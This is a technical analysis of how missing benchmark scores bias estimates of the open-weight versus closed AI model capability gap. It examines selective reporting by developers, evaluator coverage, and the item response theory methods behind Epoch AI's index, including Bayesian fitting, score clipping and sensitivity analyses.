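Index publishers do not claim that one number covers everything. Epoch AI describes its scores as meaningless in isolation but useful for comparing models. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* sets out separate indices for professions such as law, healthcare and finance, and describes them as useful but limited syntheses.

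Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which is a necessary condition for a single scale like that of Ho and colleagues to work. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could not have predicted hidden scores so closely if abilities in different fields were unrelated.

But even when results in different fields correlate strongly across all models, the gap between two particular models can vary widely from field to field. Suppose that a model's level in any field is its general level plus an independent deviation for that field, and that the standard deviation across models is 15 points for general levels and 5 points for the field deviations. The correlation between any two fields is then 15² / (15² + 5²), or 0.9. Yet the gap between one open-weight and one closed model in a given field will typically differ from their general gap by √2 × 5, or about 7 points. That is nearly as large as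 Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points.

If the deviations are independent, they largely cancel out over many fields, so the general gap is a good guide to average performance, though a poor guide to any one field. Deviations that most open-weight models share, such as weakness on newly written tests, would not cancel out, and the general gap would depend on how many such tests the index contained.

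### What this means for missing scores

Two indices with different tests can report different gaps and both be right, because they measure different things. The 22-point and 2-point gaps between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are both correct, each for its own half of the Artificial Analysis index. Whether a missing score biases an estimate depends on which tests the estimate is meant to cover and how much each one counts. Once those are stated, the gap has a definite value, and missing scores can push the estimate away from it.

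Uneven coverage within one index is harder to justify. If Opus 5.5 had scores on all nine tests and Kimi only on the five where the two were nearly level, their ratings would be based on different sets of tests. As in the two-test example, adjusting for difficulty would not fully solve this.

A full score table can also leave out important abilities, and no method of filling empty cells can recover an ability that none of the benchmarks test. Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work. They credit the products Anthropic has built around Fable, but they also think benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real work.

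## Why scores are missing and which way each cause pushes the estimate

Missing scores are sometimes nearly harmless. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used data on 4,576 open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, of which 181 (about 4%) lacked complete results. Kearns found no link between the missing results and a model's size, publication date or overall performance, and dropped the incomplete models. Their scores seem to have been missing completely at random, or close to it.

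One organisation tested all of those models. But most of the tables behind estimates of the open-closed gap are more than three-quarters empty, and many developers, evaluators and index publishers decide which cells to fill. A missing score can push a model's rating up or down, whereas a missing model can only lower its group's frontier, even if it is missing completely at random.

### What developers choose to report

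*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark that 11 large developers named when they announced 139 models in 2025. Its dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% appear in only one developer's releases and 38.5% in a single release. The most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, appears in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the fifteenth most popular in only 16%. Developers named no benchmarks for 27 of the 139 models.

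Open and closed developers report different tests. Of the benchmarks featured in closed releases, 23.7% appeared in only one closed release. The share was 39.3% for open-weight releases and 55.1% for fully open-source ones. These percentages imply that closed releases featured 76 benchmarks and open-weight releases featured 173, so at least 97 of the 173 never appeared in a closed release.

The two groups also have different favourites. The ranks below take account of how many developers and how many releases featured each test.

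| Benchmark | Rank among closed models | Rank among open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 16 | 2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, older) | 35 | 6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 24 | 11 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 1 | 4 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 2 | 11 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6 | 10 |
| Aider Polyglot (code) | 8 | 22 |

These figures probably overstate how many scores are missing. Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements and blog posts, and developers often publish more scores in technical reports. The dataset also includes models that produce images, audio or video, and a group with many specialised models will name more one-off tests.

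A developer's reason for leaving out a test determines what kind of missing data results. If a developer skips MMLU because it is old, the score is missing at random, since anyone can see the test's age. If the developer runs a test and leaves out a poor result, the score is missing not at random. The announcement looks the same in both cases. Howe tried to estimate the bias but got unstable results, and concluded that leaderboards built from the score tables in these announcements "inherit an unidentified selection bias".

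Open-weight developers' preference for older, easier tests would make raw averages understate the gap. In simulations for *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), simple averages ranked models far less accurately when missing scores were tied to difficulty than when they were missing at random. An index adjusts for difficulty, so its estimate is more at risk from developers withholding poor results than from their choosing easier tests.

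Nobody seems to have measured how much that effect changes the gap, but an example gives a rough idea. Suppose a model's scores scatter around the level its ability predicts, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and its developer publishes only the better half. The published scores will be 4 points too high on average. According to the curves in Epoch AI's methodology, 4 points in the middle of a test's range equal about 2 index points on a test like WeirdML and less than 1 on a test like ARC-AGI.

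If open and closed developers withhold results equally, most of the resulting bias cancels out. If only open-weight developers withhold results, and independent evaluators supply half of the scores for open-weight models, the estimate understates the gap by half a point to one point. The risk is greater on old tests such as GSM8K, where about 70% of the scores in *How far behind are open models?* came from developers' own reports.

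### Whom evaluators choose to test

Testing is expensive, so evaluators have to choose which models to test. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) reports that a full run of its 820 reasoning problems takes about 56 million tokens for one model at one reasoning setting, not counting grading. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes a "particular focus on plausibly-frontier level models". The strongest models overall are closed, so this focus favours testing closed models.

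Closed models can also be tested before release. In the table Epoch AI published in May 2026, some entries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are for pre-release versions. Open-weight models can wait much longer for a score. By late May, according to a reader of the WeirdML team's post, the newest open-weight model with an ARC-AGI-2 result was Kimi K2.5, from January. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had come out in April.

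The recorded frontier will be too low even if visible facts explain which models evaluators test, so that scores are missing at random. Suppose evaluators test a group's best model with probability p and always test the next best, which scores δ points lower. The recorded frontier will then be too low by (1 − p) × δ on average.

The best open-weight model is probably less likely to be tested than the best closed model, and its lead over the next rated model is probably larger. Both differences mean that missing scores lower the estimate of the open frontier more than that of the closed frontier. In March 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, was 1.6 points ahead of the next one with a rating, GLM-5. The best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 1.1 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If evaluators had an 80% chance of testing the open leader and a 95% chance of testing the closed one, the estimate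 would be too low by an average of 0.3 points for the open frontier and less than 0.1 for the closed frontier.

Leaving out a leading model entirely has a larger effect. Without Kimi K2.5, the average gap from January to May would have risen from 8.2 points to as much as 9.1. Without GPT-5.4 Pro, it would have fallen to as low as 7.8.

Testing a model late biases the estimated gap for less time than never testing it. Epoch dates each model by its release, so a score that arrives two months late still counts from release day the next time anyone calculates the gap. Until then, the published gap is too large. If no score ever arrives, corrections based on the tested models may not help. For example, Xu and colleagues' correction for lucky winners assumes a fixed pool of models.

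Skipping open-weight models only on private benchmarks has the opposite effect if, as discussed earlier, their public scores are inflated.

### Rules that drop thinly tested models

Epoch AI set a four-score minimum to keep ratings "stable and fair". Its current methodology is stricter, requiring at least four of a model's scores to lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalisation. If a model qualifies, Epoch AI keeps all its scores, including those near 0 or 1. Epoch AI's two-benchmark rule for single fields once counted only scores between 5% and 95%.

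The stricter rule makes sense because a score near 100% shows only that a model is well above the level of the test. Epoch's method starts by treating all capability levels within a very wide range as equally likely, so a model with four near-perfect scores could get almost any high rating.

The new rule can exclude both open-weight and closed models. On Epoch's published curve for ARC-AGI, models rated between about 135 and 156 should score between 10% and 90%. Kimi K2.6, rated 151.6, would be expected to score 79%, which counts towards the four. GPT-5.5 Pro, rated 159.4, would be expected to score 95%, which does not count. On a very hard test, a closed model might score 20% and an open-weight model 5%, and only the closed model's score would count. The rule is therefore more likely to exclude a closed model when the few available scores are from older tests, and an open-weight model when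 they are from the hardest tests.

The rule probably affects the leading open-weight models more, because evaluators test the leading closed models quickly and often. Since the rule depends on results Epoch can see, the absent ratings are mostly missing at random. An analyst could keep the excluded models and give them wide margins of error.

Missing ratings for open models probably had little effect on the estimated gap in spring 2026. Epoch's May table had no rating for GLM-4.5, gpt-oss-20b or Google's Gemma 4 31B. Gemma, the newest of the three, was released on 2 April. Patel and colleagues scored it at 0.17 on their scale, between Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.01 and GPT-5 at 0.58. Epoch rates those two at 146.7 and 150, so Gemma might have scored about 148 on Epoch's scale, level with Kimi K2.5. Even a rating of 150 would have raised the open frontier by less than 2 points for the 18 days before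 Kimi K2.6 came out, lowering the average gap by about 0.2 points.

Coverage may have mattered more in October 2025, when R1, rather than Qwen3-235B, set the open frontier. It is unclear whether Qwen3-235B had too few scores at the time or a lower rating at first.

### Models that closed developers hold back

A closed developer can finish a model months before outsiders can use it. Epoch lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, so any lag measured from o3 changes by 3.8 months depending on which date the analyst uses. Epoch rates o3 at 147.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released between those two dates, at 142.0. If o3 was already as good in December as the version released in April, OpenAI had an unreleased model about 5 points better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

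Other models never get a public score. Epoch's May table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. Patel and colleagues, who work at Meta, tested 53 combinations of model and reasoning setting but withheld six from their results "for confidentiality".

Safety measures may make this more common. Suppose the leading closed developer paused general release of new models to improve its protections against misuse. If its unreleased models kept improving at the closed frontier's earlier pace of 1.3 index points a month, and no rival released anything as good, the estimate would understate the gap by about another 1.3 points for each month of the pause.

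Models withheld because they are so capable are a clear case of data missing not at random, and their absence understates the gap between what the two groups of developers can build. But open-weight developers have unreleased models too. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, had a score from Artificial Analysis before its weights were available. In points,

gap between the best existing models = public gap + hidden closed lead − hidden open lead,

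where each hidden lead is the distance between a group's best existing model and its best public one.

Whether leaving out unreleased models is an error depends on the question. It doesn't matter to a company choosing a model to use today, because the company can't choose an unreleased one. But a government estimating how long it has before today's most dangerous capabilities become freely downloadable needs to count unreleased models.

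Some developers measure their unreleased models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary, Anthropic has its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few scores connect those benchmarks to the public ones, so even if Anthropic published a withheld model's rating, that rating would probably be hard to place precisely on Epoch's scale.

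### Old tests and new models

Developers and evaluators stop running tests that new models have nearly solved. By 2025, closed developers seldom featured MMLU or MATH, while open-weight developers still did fairly often. These scores are largely "missing at random" in the statistical sense, because the ages of the test and the model explain most of the omissions.

An index loses little when scores near 100% are missing. Under Epoch's formulas for a model's expected score and the noise around it, the information a benchmark score gives about the model's rating is proportional to μ × (1 − μ), where μ is the expected score. A score of 95% gives about a fifth as much information as a score of 50%, and 99% gives only 4% as much.

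Raw averages are affected more. In the two-test example, leaving out the closed model's score on the easy test turned its 10-point lead into a 10-point deficit. Differences in which tests open and closed developers choose could also make the gap look smaller, though by less.

The reverse omission, when nobody runs old models on new tests, can distort estimates of the time lag more, by making it look too short. Suppose a benchmark comes out in March and its operators test only current models. A closed model from the previous September would have scored 30%, but the first closed model with a recorded score of 30% was released in March. When an open-weight model reaches 30% in June, the measured lag is three months, although the true lag is nine.

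This problem could be common, since 28.1% of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements were released that year. It mostly makes the lag look shorter than it is, because the closed model that first reached a level is usually older than the open-weight model that matched it, and so less likely to be tested. The WeirdML team's screening should catch many of these cases, but a simple chart of first crossings would not. Evaluators could fix the problem by running a few older closed models on each new test, if developers still offer them.

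### Runs that fail

Scores can also be missing within a single benchmark. A model may run out of time, hit a length limit or return nothing because of a server error. Patel and colleagues gave each model five attempts at every problem and counted how often it returned nothing usable. Across their 53 combinations of model and setting, this failure rate ranged from zero to about 13%, with a median of 1.1%.

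The highest rates, from 8% to 13%, occurred among models set to reason at great length, which gives more time for something to go wrong, and among very small or heavily compressed open-weight models. Only the first group matters much for the gap, because tiny models do not set the open frontier.

Suppose a model averages 62% on the problems it answers, and its failures to answer are unrelated to how well it would have done. If the evaluator counts those failures as wrong answers, a 13% failure rate lowers the model's score to 54%, while the median failure rate of 1.1% lowers it by only 0.7 points.

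Patel and colleagues avoid this loss by treating failures as missing. In their example, GPT-5.4 failed on 2.3% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting. Its raw average at that setting was 61.6%, slightly below the 62.0% at the next-highest setting. When failures were treated as missing, the highest setting rated higher, at 1.23 against 1.21. Patel and colleagues call this the correct order, but each rating has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the difference is too small to show which setting is better.

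Treating every failure as missing can also be too generous. Models write far more on harder problems, so failures are probably concentrated there. The GIM ratings adjust for a problem's difficulty, which is enough if the failures are missing at random. But a model may run out of time because it is stuck on a problem it would have got wrong anyway. That failure is missing not at random, and ignoring it inflates the model's score. The fair score for the model with a 13% failure rate is therefore probably between 54% and 62%.

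Patel and colleagues do not give separate failure rates for open and closed models, but every model set to high or extra-high reasoning in their published results is closed. Counting failures as wrong would therefore tend to understate the gap on their test, and ignoring them could overstate it. On other benchmarks, open-weight models may fail more often because of the companies that host them, which would reverse both effects.

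### The causes compared

The best-supported effects on Epoch's index push in opposite directions: late or missing tests of leading open-weight models make the gap look larger than it is, and unreleased closed models make it look smaller. The rows below can't be added into a reliable total because several effects are of unknown size and the causes overlap.

| Cause | Kind of missing data | Usual effect on the gap | Evidence on size |
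|---|---|---|---|
| Developers leave out poor results | Not at random | Understates if open-weight developers do it more, overstates if closed developers do | Not measured; half a point to one index point in the example above |
| Evaluators test open-weight leaders late or never | Mostly at random | Overstates | Up to 0.9 points on Epoch's average without Kimi K2.5 |
| Evaluators skip open-weight models on private tests | Often at random | Understates if public scores are inflated | Up to four months in the earlier illustration |
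| Index rules drop thinly tested models | Mostly at random | Overstates while a new open-weight leader lacks scores | About 0.2 points at most for Gemma 4 31B |
| Closed developers hold back strong models | Not at random | Understates the gap in what developers can build | 3.8 months between o3's publication and release dates |
| Nobody runs new models on old tests | Mostly at random | Understates in raw averages if closed models skip more of them; little effect on an index | A 95% score carries a fifth of the information of a 50% score |
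| Nobody runs old closed models on new tests | Mostly at random | Understates the time lag | Not measured |
| Runs fail or time out | Partly not at random | Understates if failures count as wrong and closed models reason longer | Median failure rate of 1.1%, highest about 13%, in Patel and colleagues' tests |

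## Whether item response theory can make up for missing scores

Item response theory (IRT), the method behind Epoch's index, corrects for some models having taken easier tests than others, but it uses only the available scores. Whether it can also make up for withheld results and skipped tests depends on how shared tests link the models and why the scores are missing.

### The equation behind Epoch's index

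Epoch AI predicts a model's score on a benchmark with one equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

Capability is the model's rating on the index. Each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose rating equals that difficulty should score 50% on the benchmark. The slope sets how fast the expected score rises around that point. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve as capability increases, and the curve is nearly flat close to 0% and 100%.

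Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model rated 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model rated 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score of a model rated 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but only over a narrow range of ability. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record rating of 174. On these curves, Fable should score 99.8% on ARC-AGI and a model rated 10 points lower should score 98%, so ARC-AGI barely separates the two. On WeirdML, they should score 91% and 82%.

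Solving the equation for capability turns a score into a rating:

capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope.

A score of 70% on ARC-AGI implies a rating of 149.4, while the same score on WeirdML implies 156.0. Near the midpoint, one index point corresponds to a difference in expected score of 5.25 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. If scores typically differ from their expected value by 10 percentage points, a rating based on a single score has a standard error of about 1.9 index points for ARC-AGI and 5 for WeirdML. The index reduces these errors by combining many scores.

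### How shared tests put models on one scale

The difficulty of each test isn't known in advance, so it has to be estimated from the same scores used to rate the models. Suppose an open-weight model has scores on tests A and B, and a closed model has scores on B and C. Their scores on B can be compared directly. If other models have scores on both B and C, those scores show how much harder C is than B, so the closed model's score on C also helps compare the two.

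Item response theory cannot determine the gap if open-weight and closed models share no tests. Ho and colleagues point out that adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between capability and difficulty. They therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. This is enough when shared tests link all the models, directly or indirectly. But if open-weight models had taken one set of tests and closed models another, an analyst could add 10 points to the capability of every open-weight model and the difficulty of every test in their set, which would change the gap by 10 points without changing any predicted score.

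If the two groups share only one test, the estimated gap between them depends only on the scores on that test. Suppose five open-weight and five closed models took it, and we already know from the other tests exactly how the models within each group compare. With the same noise of 10 percentage points, the standard error of the gap is 1.2 index points if the shared test is as steep as ARC-AGI and 3.2 if it is as shallow as WeirdML. The closed frontier gains 1.3 points a month, so these errors equal about one month and two and a half months of progress, respectively.

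Adding more benchmarks run on only one group of models would not reduce this error. At least 97 of the 173 benchmarks in the open-weight announcements that Baack and colleagues studied never appeared in a closed release. Unless someone else ran closed models on them, those benchmarks can help compare Qwen with DeepSeek, but not either one with GPT-5.

A fault in a shared test also causes more error when open and closed models have few tests in common. If they share only one test, and open-weight developers have trained on questions like those in it, the estimated gap is wrong by the full amount that this training inflated their models' scores. The error is about a fifth as large if the groups share five equally informative tests and only one has this problem.

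Epoch's table is better connected than these examples. Ho and colleagues note that Epoch ran many of the same models on a large share of its own benchmarks. The connection is weakest for a new open-weight model whose scores come mainly from its developer's launch report.

### The score that the curve implies for an empty cell

IRT does not write numbers into empty cells. But once the fit has produced ratings, difficulties and slopes, the equation gives an expected score for every cell. If an analyst typed those expected scores into the empty cells and repeated a least-squares fit, the ratings would stay the same, because the new cells would lie exactly on the fitted curves. Leaving a cell empty therefore affects the rating in the same way as entering the predicted score. (Actually entering it would be a mistake, since the table would then seem to contain more evidence than it does.)

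In the earlier two-test example, the closed model scored 90 on the easy test and 50 on the hard one. The open-weight model scored 85 on the easy test, and its score of 35 on the hard one was missing. The value the equation gives for the missing score depends on how steep the hard test's curve is compared with the easy test's.

| Slope of the hard test | Implied score | Gap in the averages |
|---|---|---|
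| Half that of the easy test | 44 | 5.4 |
| The same | 39 | 8.2 |
| Twice that of the easy test | 28 | 13.3 |
| True score | 35 | 10 |

All three estimates are far more accurate than the 15-point lead that raw averages gave the open-weight model. But the slopes are estimated from other models that took both tests, so if few did, the analyst may not know which row applies.

The implied score can also be wrong when the slopes are right, because the equation represents each model's capability with a single number. Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. If nobody had run Claude on GeoBench, its rating would have depended more on its coding results and might have been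 too high.

On average, the equation explained 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues calculated these figures from scores they had used to fit the equation. The figures are encouraging, but the equation would probably predict missing scores less accurately.

### From the Rosetta Stone paper to a Bayesian index

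Ho and colleagues published their method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in December 2025. They estimated the ratings, difficulties and slopes by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared prediction errors, and added a small penalty on extreme values. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of the five authors worked there.

The paper acknowledges weaknesses that affect sparse tables. Its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have done well on them and most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. The method also uses one overall score per benchmark instead of the answers to individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight without adding information. Epoch's current index still uses overall scores, and FrontierMath makes up four of its entries, so a model without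 any FrontierMath results lacks all four.

In November 2026, Álvarez and Barry replaced the ECI's old fitting method with a Bayesian model (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, they made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare AI models directly.

| | Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Epoch's index since November 2026 |
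|---|---|---|
| Fitting method | Least squares | Bayesian |
| Prediction errors | Count equally at every score level | Count more near 0% and 100%, where noise should be smaller |
| Uncertainty | How far a rating can move before the total error rises by 5% | 90% credible interval |
| Fixed points | WinoGrande, difficulty 0 and slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, GPT-5 at 150 |

A Bayesian fit begins with a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that predict the scores well. Epoch's standard fit produces 4,000 complete sets of plausible ratings, difficulties and slopes. An analyst can count the share of sets in which an open-weight model has a higher rating than a particular closed one. A catch-up rule like Epoch's 5% threshold requires this comparison.

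Individual intervals are less useful for comparing two models. GPT-5 has no interval because it is now exactly 150 in every set, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not to the model it is being compared with.

The revision does not account for why scores are missing. According to Epoch's methodology, the model is fitted only to benchmark scores, and its equation has no term for whether a developer ran a test and kept the result private. A 90% credible interval is therefore reliable only if the scores are missing at random and the curve is about right.

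### How to treat a score of 100%

Epoch now models the noise in scores with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 but not 0 or 1. Before fitting, Epoch therefore changes scores of 100% to 99.9% and 0% to 0.1%, a step called clipping. Less than two weeks after the new method came out, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of limit affects the ratings.

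This is possible because, in the equations, a tiny change in score on the flat top of the curve corresponds to a large change in capability. The next table shows what a perfect score alone implies under three limits. It uses noise of 0.1 (10 percentage points at the middle of the curve), the value on which Epoch centres its starting assumption for a typical benchmark.

| A score of 100% entered as | Expected score that fits it best | Implied rating above the difficulty, ARC-AGI curve | Implied rating above the difficulty, WeirdML curve |
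|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.4% | 17 points | 45 points |
| 99.9%, Epoch's limit | 98.8% | 21 points | 55 points |
| 99.99% | 99.3% | 23 points | 61 points |

A model's other scores keep one perfect score from raising its rating much. Suppose a model has four scores near 50% that all imply the same rating, plus a perfect score on a test 12 points easier than that rating. If all five tests are as steep as ARC-AGI and their curves stay fixed, the perfect score raises the rating by about 1 point with Epoch's limit and by 0.5 points with a limit of 99%. The half-point difference equals less than two weeks of progress. It would be larger for a model with several perfect scores, and in Epoch's real fit the difficulties and slopes can also change.

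A rule of thumb based only on the size of the noise understates how much near-perfect scores count. It gives a score with an expected value of 98.8% about one-twentieth of the weight of a score in the middle of the curve, while the full beta distribution gives it about one-sixth.

The limit probably affects closed models more, because the strongest models get most of the perfect scores. Kimi K3, with an estimated rating of 155.5, should score about 89% on ARC-AGI, against 99.8% for Claude Fable 5.2. If so, moving the limit closer to 100% would raise closed ratings more than open ones and make the gap look larger. Epoch's rule against rating models on near-perfect scores alone reduces the problem.

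Faulty questions can have the opposite effect. Ho and colleagues warn that errors in a benchmark put a ceiling on the score any model can reach. If the answer key were wrong for 8% of the questions, a perfect model would score about 92%, which on the ARC-AGI curve implies a rating of only 157. The fitted slope would adjust somewhat, but a ceiling like this tends to hide differences between the strongest models.

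### A simulation in which the hard tests are missing

IRT works best when scores are missing because of the test rather than the result. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* demonstrated this in May 2026 using simulated data with known true abilities. In its main experiment, 10 systems took up to 10 tests of varying difficulty, with 100 pass-or-fail attempts on each. Up to 70% of the scores were then deleted, either at random or with a bias related to difficulty. A rank correlation measured how closely the estimated ranking of the systems matched the true one, with 1 meaning the two orders were identical.

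The rank correlation for simple averages fell as low as 0.24 when missing cells were tied to difficulty, and 0.77 when they were missing at random. The average correlation for IRT was at least 0.993 in every condition. In a separate set of runs with only 30% coverage and missing cells strongly tied to difficulty, it stayed above 0.95 as long as each system had taken at least two tests and each test had been taken by at least three systems.

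In the paper's example of how averages can mislead, a strong system that takes only hard tests and a weak one that takes only easy tests can both average 73%, although their abilities differ by 2.5 units on a scale where the true abilities ran from about −1.5 to 2. IRT can separate them because it uses other systems' results to estimate how hard each test is.

The result is good evidence against comparing open and closed models by raw averages, but weaker evidence that an index measures the gap correctly. A rank correlation measures only whether the models are in the correct order, and a fit could rank all ten perfectly while putting the first two twice as far apart as they really are. Estimates of the time lag between open and closed models depend on such distances. The real tables are also emptier than the simulated ones, with coverage between 6% and 24% unless the analyst drops many models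 and benchmarks.

The simulated scores came from the same equation that the IRT fit used, so no system had special strengths and no developer had trained on the questions. The paper says this was a deliberate choice to isolate the effect of uneven difficulty. The simulation also had no scores withheld for being low, and the paper warns that data missing not at random may still bias IRT estimates.

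### Scores withheld because they were bad

IRT can estimate a test's difficulty from other models' scores, but only a model's own score can show that it did unexpectedly badly on that test. If a developer runs its model on many tests and publishes only the scores that are higher than the model's true capability predicts, IRT can't distinguish a lucky or well-prepared model from a more capable one.

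The error grows with the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, twice that in the earlier example of withheld scores, the upper half of the results averages 0.1 × √(2/π), or 0.08, above the expected score. Near the midpoint, 8 percentage points correspond to 1.5 index points on the ARC-AGI curve and 4 on the WeirdML curve. The frontier advances 1.3 index points a month, so the error equals 1.2 months of progress on the ARC-AGI curve and 3.1 months on the WeirdML curve.

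Withholding half of all results is an extreme case, so the table also includes two milder ones, in which the developer withholds only the results furthest below expectation.

| Share of results withheld | Average excess of published scores | Error on the ARC-AGI curve | Error on the WeirdML curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 2.0 percentage points | 0.4 points, or 0.3 months | 1.0 points, or 0.8 months |
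| Lowest 20% | 3.5 percentage points | 0.7 points, or 0.5 months | 1.8 points, or 1.3 months |
| Lowest 50% | 8.0 percentage points | 1.5 points, or 1.2 months | 4.0 points, or 3.1 months |

The figures in months depend slightly on the pace of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, or about 1.2 a month. At that pace, the bottom row would become 1.3 and 3.4 months.

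Publishing more scores does not reduce the bias if the developer selects all of them in the same way. With 16 scores instead of four, random errors shrink by half but the excess stays at 8 points. If the developer hides the lower half of the results, the remaining scores scatter by only about 6 percentage points around their average instead of 10. A Bayesian fit may then underestimate the noise in the tests and give a narrower uncertainty range.

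The effect on the gap depends on which developers withhold bad results. If they all did so to the same degree, the fit would underestimate the tests' difficulty, but the ratings would hardly change. If only the developer of the leading open-weight model did so, and no one else had tested the model, a measured gap of 8 points could correspond to a true gap of 9.5 points on tests like ARC-AGI or 12 points on tests like WeirdML.

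Developers may also select results less neatly in practice, since they don't know their model's true capability either and can compare a result only with what they expected or what a rival scored. A developer who drops every test on which a rival wins might withhold a result that was normal for its model, and the resulting error would depend on how strong the rival was.

### Four skills instead of one

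Some of the apparent noise in a one-number index comes from real differences between skills. An index that rated each skill separately would need more data, but it could better predict an untested model's scores without assuming that a good coding model is equally good with images.

In the summer of 2026, a research team applied item response theory to the table that was only 6% full. The team gave every test-taker four abilities and every benchmark four weights that set how much each ability counted. In the fitted model, the four abilities corresponded to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests.

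Without further assumptions, repeated runs on the same data gave two different sets of abilities, because both explained the scores about equally well. Some test-takers were groups of people, so the team first required, for example, that experts be at least as good as generalists at everything, but the runs still gave different results. All ten runs settled on the same four abilities only when the team also assumed that each new model in a family usually improves on the one before it. Four of the ten runs still rated the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on agent tasks, but the results for the leading models did not change.

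The final version predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did, which supports the idea that benchmarks measure several skills. But the left-out scores had all been published, so this comparison has the same limit as Zeng and Papailiopoulos's test of their prediction tool.

The family assumption is reasonable, and scores can outweigh it when a release has enough of them. Where scores are missing, the assumption partly determines the rating. The eight benchmarks that most clearly define the older question-answering skill had no results for models released after mid-2024, so the ratings of today's leading models on that skill come from the assumption that new releases improve. The assumed improvement depends on the time between releases, not the number of releases. A comparison of open and closed models on that skill would therefore mostly reflect how good each family's last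 tested model was and how much time had passed since its release.

Estimating the gap separately for four skills also requires open and closed models to have taken some of the same tests of each skill. If they share many science tests but almost no agent tests, the data could support a fairly precise estimate of the science gap, but the estimate of the agent gap would depend mostly on assumptions. A single-score index doesn't need shared tests of every skill because it assumes that the science gap applies to the other skills too.

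### Modelling the chance that a score appears

Analysts cannot remove the bias from withheld scores without assuming something about those scores, but they can state the assumption and show how the estimated gap changes as they vary it. One way is to add a second equation to the item response model for the probability that a developer publishes a score. In a simple version, the odds of publication rise with the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds its expected value.

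If a score exactly as expected has even odds of being published, and those odds double with each standard deviation above expectation, published scores average about 3 percentage points too high. If the odds quadruple instead, published scores average about 5 points too high. These errors equal roughly 0.6 and 1 index points on the ARC-AGI curve, and about 1.5 and 2.5 on the WeirdML curve.

The filled cells alone provide little evidence about which of these rates is right. Howe's attempts to estimate a similar quantity from published tables gave unstable answers, as described earlier. It would be more useful to set several rates in advance, refit the index with each, and report the gap from each. An outside evaluator could also rerun tests that a developer left out of its launch report. If the model does worse on those tests than its rating predicts, the results give a direct estimate of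 how selective the developer was.

The second equation should apply only to tests that the developer may have run, which excludes benchmarks released after the launch report. A missing score is more suspicious if the developer reported that test for its previous model than if it has never used the test.

### Lowering the implied scores by a stated amount

Another approach is to adjust the missing scores directly, without changing the chance of publication. The analyst fits the index, fills the suspicious cells with the expected scores plus random noise, lowers those scores by a stated amount and refits the index. Repeating this with several random fills preserves the uncertainty about the missing scores. With a reduction of zero, the ratings should stay about the same. The analyst can then try reductions of 5, 10 and 15 percentage points to see how quickly the gap grows.

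In the example where the developer hides half of the results, the expected scores in the empty cells should be reduced by 16 points. The hidden scores average 8 points below what the model's true capability predicts, and the expected scores are 8 points above it because the fitted rating is too high.

Lowering the estimated score for every empty cell would overcorrect by a lot. Suppose a model has scores on 14 of Epoch's 59 benchmarks, about 24%. Lowering the other 45 estimates by 16 points each would reduce the model's average by about 12 points. That correction assumes the developer ran all 45 tests and hid every result, but most of those cells are probably empty because nobody ran the test.

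The same calculation can show what scores would overturn a conclusion. Suppose an open-weight model trails by 8 index points and scores 50% on half of a set of tests as shallow as WeirdML. To close the gap, it would have to score about 81% on the half with missing scores. On tests as steep as ARC-AGI, it would need more than 100%. Missing scores could therefore change the size of an 8-point gap much more easily than they could close it.

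### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who does not trust any particular assumption can calculate the smallest and largest gaps that the missing scores allow. If each missing score could be anything from 0% to 100%, the range is too wide to be useful, as the two-test example showed. The range narrows if the analyst limits how far a missing score can be from its expected value.

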